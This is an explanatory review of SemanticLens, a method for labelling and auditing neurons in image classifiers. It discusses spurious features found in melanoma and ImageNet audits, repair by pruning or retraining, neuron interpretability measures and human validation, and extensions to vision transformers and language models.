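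This result depends strongly on the lists. Most of the phrases describe the object itself, so a neuron for anything around the object counts as a mismatch. But background can be useful evidence, and the lists are inconsistent about it. "Grassland" is spurious for an ox, while "Camouflaged in grass" and "Running through snow" are valid for a red fox, and "Open water view" is valid for a pier. Whether a network may use such cues depends on its purpose. A network that uses water to identify piers can be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but a wildlife survey needs one that recognises a fox in a car park. The finding that no class was free of spurious or background features is therefore less alarming than it sounds, although the steel drum case would be a concern with almost any list.

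Adding phrases to a list can also change the result even if the network stays the same. Each score is a maximum, so a new phrase can raise it but never lower it. Extra valid phrases can therefore make a network look better, and extra spurious phrases can make it look worse. For example, if the auditor of the made-up neuron above added "working in tropical fields" to the valid list, and the neuron's similarity to that phrase was 0.26, its valid score would rise from 0.02 to 0.06.

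A missing phrase can also affect an audit, as it can affect labelling. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which two methods labelled a neuron for shops with related terms, such as "trader name", until the missing concepts were added to the list. A bad suggestion does no harm there, because the algorithm discards any concept that fits the neuron less well than the existing ones. SemanticLens labels are similarly protected because only the best-fitting phrase counts. But there is no such safeguard when phrases are divided into valid and spurious, because the auditor alone decides which list each phrase belongs on.

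### Skin cancer

For the medical audit, Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions, using ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 magnified photographs. They added a penalty on activations during training, which tends to make neurons more specific, so this network was probably easier to audit than one a hospital might buy.

Dermatology already has a list of valid concepts in the ABCDE rule, a guide to the visible signs of melanoma: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. The researchers turned each into phrases, such as "ragged border", "blue-white veil" and "larger than 6mm". They also wrote phrases for harmless lesions and other skin diseases, and a list of spurious concepts that included hairs, ink marks, rulers, plasters and reddened skin. A single photograph cannot show change over time, so the phrases for "evolving" include surface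 signs such as bleeding and crusts. Diameter is also a poor fit, because a picture scaled to a fixed number of pixels doesn't show size in millimetres unless it includes a ruler, which is on the spurious list.

The foundation model was WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. The researchers used 20 concept examples per neuron instead of 30 because the test set had only 2,533 images. They found neurons for valid signs, such as the blue-white veil and irregular streaks, and spurious neurons for red skin, blue plasters and measuring scales. The relevance scores showed that the network used the spurious neurons. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", and scales counted slightly more towards "melanoma".

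The plaster neuron is dangerous because it could lead the network to miss a melanoma that is next to a plaster. None of the melanoma pictures in the test set contained a plaster or reddened skin. If the training pictures were similar, the rule "plaster means no melanoma" had no exceptions in the data, and ordinary test accuracy could not reveal the problem.

### Pruning and retraining

The researchers tried two repairs. In the first, they pruned the 40 neurons with spurious labels from the 512 in the penultimate layer, without further training. In the second, they used the concept examples to find training pictures with artefacts, removed those pictures, and retrained the network while pasting hand-made artefacts onto random images. Random pasting puts artefacts on melanomas and harmless moles alike, so they no longer help the network tell the two apart.

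Both repairs improved accuracy on test pictures without artefacts. Dreyer and colleagues report that accuracy for melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, but do not say which repair produced this. The difference is small. 1.4 percentage points would be at most 35 pictures even across the whole test set of 2,533, and only some of those pictures show melanomas.

They then added artefacts to clean test pictures. For red skin, they mixed 30% of a uniform pink into every pixel. For rulers and plasters, they cut the object out of a real picture *A* with a soft mask *M*, whose values run from 0 to 1, and laid it over a clean picture *D*:

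$$D_{\text{poisoned}} = D \circ (1 - M) + A \circ M$$

Here $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. To make the mask, they trained a detector for the artefact on the network's own activations and computed which pixels it responded to. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that detectors of this kind often learn something that merely accompanies the intended concept, so the mask could cut out more or less than the plaster.

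The pruned network was only slightly less sensitive to the artefacts than the original. Adding red still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20%. Only retraining strongly reduced the sensitivity to all three artefacts. The retrained network was trained on images with pasted artefacts, so this result does not show how it would handle artefacts missing from those images. Fraunhofer HHI lists both pruning and data cleaning as ways to act on an audit, but on this evidence pruning alone does little to fix the problem.

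Pruning the neurons labelled "red skin" did not work, which suggests that other neurons encode much of the concept. A neuron labelled "irregular border" may also respond weakly to redness, which its concept examples would not show, and many weak responses can add up to a strong one. Earlier layers still detect the colour after pruning and pass this information to the remaining 472 neurons. A label is therefore good evidence that a neuron responds to a concept, but neurons without that label may respond to it too.

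The direction of the error is also puzzling. The audit had found that red skin counts towards "other", so adding red to a non-melanoma picture should have made the correct answer more likely. Accuracy fell instead, possibly because the pink tint covers the lesion as well as the skin around it, and a change in the lesion's colour may look like a sign of melanoma. If so, the test measured a different fault from the one the audit had found. Either way, the relevance scores did not predict the effect of the added colour.

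*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive version of SemanticLens in which the user can turn a component up or down. A setting *m* between −1 and 1 changes the component's activation *a* to *a*(1 + *m*), so −1 switches it off. In the paper's example, a model had misclassified a melanoma because somebody had added the word "regular" to the picture. Switching off the component with the highest relevance for written marks restored the answer "melanoma". This corrected one prediction, whereas the pruning experiment tested whether a repair holds across a whole test set.

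The added word misled WhyLesionCLIP, which the melanoma audit had also used to judge what neurons represent. WhyLesionCLIP may therefore share the original CLIP's bias towards lettering, which would matter for neurons whose concept examples show the numbers on a ruler.

### From scores to a verdict

SemanticLens has no fixed threshold for passing or failing a network. The audit formulas suggest zero as the boundary for an alignment score, but Dreyer and colleagues used higher label thresholds that differed between analyses. The 2.8% relevance cutoff applies only to the ox audit. Setting cutoffs separately for each analysis is reasonable for exploring one network, but it makes audits hard to compare, and an auditor who can choose the cutoffs after seeing the results can influence the outcome.

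The VGG-16 matched the valid list less well than the larger ResNets did, partly because many of its neurons matched neither list. The auditor therefore understood less of the VGG-16, but it did not necessarily behave worse. Dreyer and colleagues leave to future work whether alignment scores correlate with actual misbehaviour. Until somebody tests this on many networks, an auditor can use the scores to decide what to examine, but needs behavioural tests to establish that a fault exists.

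### Use under the EU AI Act

Fraunhofer HHI says that complying with rules such as the EU AI Act requires understanding each component of a model. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show that their systems comply, either through internal controls or through an outside assessor called a notified body. They need evidence from design and development through to monitoring after release. An audit with SemanticLens could supply part of that evidence, for example by documenting a developer's search for neurons that respond to rulers and what the developer did about them.

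Labarta and colleagues address the Act's record-keeping duties with a software design meant to let an auditor reconstruct which model, data and settings produced an explanation. They state that nobody has yet validated its benefit for the people who build such systems, and their examples are demonstrations. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a company, regulator or notified body using SemanticLens in a real audit or a conformity assessment under the Act.

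Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes CABCA, a specification for translating legal requirements into measurable criteria and monitoring them throughout a system's life. Autischer (2026) used the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue to carry out a complete self-certification of a system that recognises emotions in faces. Technical tests revealed reliability problems that a review of the documents alone could have missed, and completing the catalogue still fell short of complying with the Act. SemanticLens could be one of the technical tests in such a procedure, but someone would first have to set the concept lists and cutoffs and decide how much spurious relevance is too much.

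## How interpretable the neurons are, and where the method stops working

Suppose half of a neuron's concept examples show dogs, with vectors at (1, 0), and the other half show cars, at (0, 1). Their average, the neuron's semantic embedding, is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both "dog" and "car". A neuron for dogs alone would have a similarity of 1 to "dog". If the foundation model placed "dog in a car" halfway between the two, that label would match the average perfectly, although none of the pictures shows a dog in a car. This error can't be detected from the semantic embedding alone, so Dreyer and colleagues add measures of how well a neuron's examples fit together.

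### Clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy

Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of a neuron's concept examples. If the foundation model's vectors for the *n* examples are $v_1, \dots, v_n$, then

$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \neq i} s(v_i, v_j) = \frac{n}{n-1}\left( \lVert \bar{v} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{n} \right)$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average of the vectors after scaling each to length 1. The second form is faster to compute. It also shows that clarity depends on the length of the average, which the alignment score ignores. The three crops from the earlier example, at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, so their clarity is 0.787. For a neuron with 15 dogs and 15 cars, 210 of the 435 pairs match perfectly and the others not at all, which gives 0.483.

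A neuron whose examples all share one vague theme could also score 0.483. To tell the two cases apart, the software splits the examples into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm, adds up the vectors in each group, and computes the clarity of the two sums. Polysemanticity is 1 minus the result:

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - s\Big( \sum_{v \in V^{(1)}} v, \; \sum_{v \in V^{(2)}} v \Big)$$

For the dogs and cars, the two sums are at right angles, so their clarity is 0 and the neuron's polysemanticity is 1.

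The algorithm makes two groups even when there is only one theme. If it separates the first of the three crops from the other two, that neuron gets a polysemanticity of 0.29. The measure also doesn't count themes. A neuron for dogs, cars and boats, all at right angles to each other, also scores 1, because two of the themes end up in one group. In *SPICE*, a 2026 paper on explaining polysemantic neurons, Lee, Kwon and colleagues criticise methods that fix the number of clusters in advance, arguing that this limits their use on transformers in particular.

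Redundancy describes a whole set of *m* neurons. It is the average similarity of each neuron to its nearest neighbour:

$$I_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max_{j \neq k} \, s(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j)$$

Two dog neurons at (1, 0) and a car neuron at (0, 1) have a redundancy of (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. A network may still need all of its neurons when redundancy is high. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of zebra stripes and striped boarfish stripes, which are similar in meaning but which a network needs to tell apart.

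### Agreement with human judgement

Dreyer and colleagues ran three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with over 218 participants, to test whether the measures match what people see. In the similarity study, participants saw three sets of ten images, two from one neuron and one from another. They picked the odd set out, then rated their confidence and how similar that set was to the others. In the clarity study, they rated how easily they could recognise a common theme. In the polysemanticity study, they said whether a grid of 20 images had one theme, two, three or more, or none.

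The computed measures correlated with human answers at above 0.74. Similarity scores from more recent and capable versions of CLIP matched people's judgments more closely. The polysemanticity measure predicted people's answers better than clarity did, which supports having two separate measures.

These correlations include only participants whose results passed a filter. The researchers kept 59 of 108 results for similarity, 74 of 90 for clarity and 85 of 108 for polysemanticity. These total 218, so the number of participants seems to leave out the 88 results that failed. Some filtering is reasonable because Mechanical Turk workers have a financial reason to hurry. In the clarity and polysemanticity studies, the filter used control questions with known answers, such as recognising a grid that mixed images from two neurons. The correlations in those studies also drew on other questions.

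The similarity filter is harder to defend because one of its two rules selects participants partly by their similarity ratings, which the study then compares with the embeddings. That rule removed participants whose confidence did not relate to their similarity ratings as the researchers expected. The other rule removed those who found fewer than 55% of the outliers. Together, the rules removed 45% of the results, so the correlation for similarity is probably lower among people in general.

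Participants found the outlier in 85.6% of cases, and the embeddings in over 97%. Dropping the weakest participants should raise the human score, so filtering doesn't explain the gap. But the correct answer was the set that came from a different neuron, so the result shows that the embeddings are good at matching sets of images that belong together, which is easier than saying what the images have in common.

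All the neurons in these studies came from the last feature layers of ResNets. Dreyer and colleagues also used the measures on VGGs and vision transformers, where nobody has checked them against human judgement in this way.

### Training networks to have clearer neurons

Fraunhofer HHI presents the measures as a way to make models more interpretable without costly user studies. Dreyer and colleagues tried this by training small networks on a subset of ImageNet. They describe the subset as having 26 classes, but they list 37. They computed the measures with DINOv2 on 50 concept examples per neuron.

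In one experiment, they added a penalty on the activations $Z_i$ of the penultimate layer to the usual training loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{k^{+}} \sum_{i} |Z_i|$$

Here $k^{+}$ is the number of neurons with non-zero activation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes activations towards zero, which favours keeping a neuron active only where it helps. The table gives percentages for networks trained without the penalty and with $\lambda = 80$.

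| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| ResNet50 | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

Clarity rose in all four networks. Redundancy fell sharply in three but rose slightly in the VGG with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Polysemanticity hardly changed in two of the networks.

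Dreyer and colleagues do not report how the penalty affected accuracy. A developer would want to know whether clearer neurons make the classifier worse, especially since $\lambda$ was 80 times as large here as in the melanoma network. They also excluded neurons that never reached 0.5% relevance, without saying how many remained. If the penalty made many neurons inactive, the remaining neurons had fewer possible near-duplicates, which alone could lower redundancy.

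A second experiment tested dropout, which switches off a random 40% of neurons at each training step. Dropout raised clarity from 41.8% to 47.1% in the plain VGG-13 and from 35.5% to 39.6% in the other VGG, but changed the ResNets by only about one percentage point. Redundancy rose in both VGGs, as one would expect if a network needs backups for neurons that may be switched off. One VGG neuron had responded to both feathers and sunsets, and its closest match in the network trained with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers.

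Longer training does not reliably make neurons clearer. On full ImageNet, the longer-trained ResNet50v2 has clearer neurons than ResNet50, but on the subset, the clarity of a ResNet34 fell from 45.7% after 39 passes over the data to 43.3% after 399. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that networks may memorise the small dataset instead of learning general features.

### What the strongest examples leave out

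All three measures use the same top-activating images as the semantic embedding, so they also miss a neuron's weaker responses. A neuron that responds to dogs at full strength and to cars at half strength could have high clarity and low polysemanticity, and an auditor would have no reason to look further. How much the measures miss depends on the dataset. In the melanoma audit, the twentieth-strongest example reached over 40% of a neuron's highest activation on average, so the examples usually left out responses weaker than that.

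In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues describe parts of language models using more than just the strongest activations. For each neuron, their method, PRISM, samples 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of activations, turns them into vectors with a text-embedding model, and sorts them into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster based on the 20 excerpts in it that activate the neuron most strongly. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL that earlier researchers had called possibly monosemantic, PRISM found a wide range of unrelated concepts.

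SemanticLens could likewise compute one vector per cluster instead of one per neuron. A search for "car" would then find the neuron for dogs and cars, though there would be more vectors to store and inspect. But PRISM still samples only the top 1%. Kopf and colleagues tested descriptions over different parts of the activation range. Descriptions for the top quarter did about as well as the standard ones, and those for lower quarters did worse.

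A neuron can also have a clear function that its examples do not reveal. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that SemanticLens is ineffective for components that examples cannot describe, and that abstract concepts score low on clarity. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), found extreme cases, such as features that respond to a particular row or column of the image regardless of content. The top images for such a feature could have nothing in common except where the feature responds, so it would score low on clarity despite its simple function.

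### Vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and uses attention layers to pass information between them. In Dreyer and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet models, vision transformers had less clear neurons than ResNets. They attribute this partly to the activation function. Many ResNet neurons output zero unless their pattern is present, whereas transformer neurons can take positive or negative values and combine several signals. The researchers therefore treated each transformer neuron as two, one described by its highest activations and the other by its lowest.

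CRP was not available for these networks, so the researchers enlarged the grid of a neuron's activations over the tokens and used it as a heatmap to crop the examples. The heatmap shows where the neuron is active, but attention may have brought in information from elsewhere in the image, so a crop can miss what the neuron responded to. The heatmap also provides no relevance scores, and the preprint audits only convolutional networks.

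The preprint calls SemanticLens a universal explanation method. A few months later, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, wrote that it was not directly applicable to CLIP's vision transformer, because the transformer's internal units are hard to interpret and there was no method for scoring their relevance. Five of the six authors had worked on SemanticLens. Their new method trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on CLIP's last layer and labels its features in the same way as SemanticLens labels neurons. To score relevance, it multiplies a feature's activation $a_j$ by the gradient of the output *y*, which here is the similarity between an image and a text:

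$$R_j \approx a_j \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Multiplying a feature's activation by its gradient estimates how much the similarity would fall without the feature. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.03, switching it off should lower the similarity by about 0.06. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation, so the researchers tested the scores by switching features off. Following the order given by these scores lowered the output faster than following the orders given by the other methods they tried.

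Most of the 17,455 SAE features in one CLIP model had unexpectedly low clarity. But clarity correlated at 0.75 with how strongly a feature activated, so the features that matter most to a prediction tend to be easier to understand, and an auditor can start with those.

The method also flags features that contribute far more to a wrong image than they usually do to images of the class. People inspected the flagged features and found over 220 failure cases. Some came from ambiguous words, such as "crane", which matched both the bird and the machine. Others came from lettering in the picture. SemanticLens relies on CLIP to interpret text, so a search for an ambiguous word can fail in the same way.

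For a skin-cancer classifier built on WhyLesionCLIP's vectors, two of the most relevant features were red or pink backgrounds, which counted towards "not melanoma". When the researchers added red to the images, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. The relevance scores had predicted the direction of these changes, unlike in the earlier melanoma audit. The researchers then retrained the classifier with random changes to the red feature, which reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy from 20.6 to 5.1 percentage points.

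*From What to How* covers only CLIP's last layer. Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, and asked people to rate SAE features and plain neurons without knowing which was which. Both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. Middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some of their features responded to things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

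They also tested whether a small set of features could reproduce a network's decision. They kept the most important features in each layer, replaced the others with typical values, and measured how much of the score for the correct class remained, averaged over sets of different sizes. With SAE features, 94.1% remained in a standard vision transformer and 82.3% in CLIP, compared with 61.4% and 32.4% with neurons. This is strong evidence that SAE features are a better starting point than neurons for auditing transformers.

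Kim and colleagues annotated 6,600 features by hand, the kind of work that SemanticLens aims to avoid. They argue that automatic labelling with CLIP misses subtle concepts. For example, one early feature responds to L-shaped corners only when they line up with the patch grid, a concept few auditors would think to list.

*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) combines relevance scores for SAE features with controls that let a user turn a feature up or down for a single image. According to idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), a team at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics adds an explanatory layer to the vision model. The layer translates each image patch into labelled concepts, showing which regions contributed to a result.

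### Language models and larger systems

The experiments in the SemanticLens paper use only image models, although its title refers to "large AI models". Most are classifiers from the ResNet and VGG families, which are far smaller than today's leading AI systems. Dreyer and colleagues expect the method to work wherever a suitable foundation model exists, but leave text, audio, video and generative models to future work.

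PRISM gives some idea of what to expect in language models. To test a description of a component, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit the description. They then computed an AUC, which here is the probability that one of these texts activates the component more strongly than a random text does.

| Components | Best method with one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
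|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, SAE features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Choosing the best of five descriptions favours PRISM because only one of the five has to be right. On average, its descriptions do no better than chance for Llama's neurons, and the best competing method reaches only 0.59. Descriptions that score this low would be a poor basis for an audit, and Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards.

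Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons are easier to describe reliably than SAE features, whereas Kim and colleagues found the reverse in vision transformers. They measured different things. Kim and colleagues asked people whether a feature's examples made sense, while Kopf and colleagues checked whether new texts written from a description would activate the feature. SAE features are inactive on most texts, so a slightly wrong description may produce texts that don't activate the feature at all. A feature can therefore have clear examples and still be hard to describe precisely, and SemanticLens's clarity measure would detect only whether the examples are clear.
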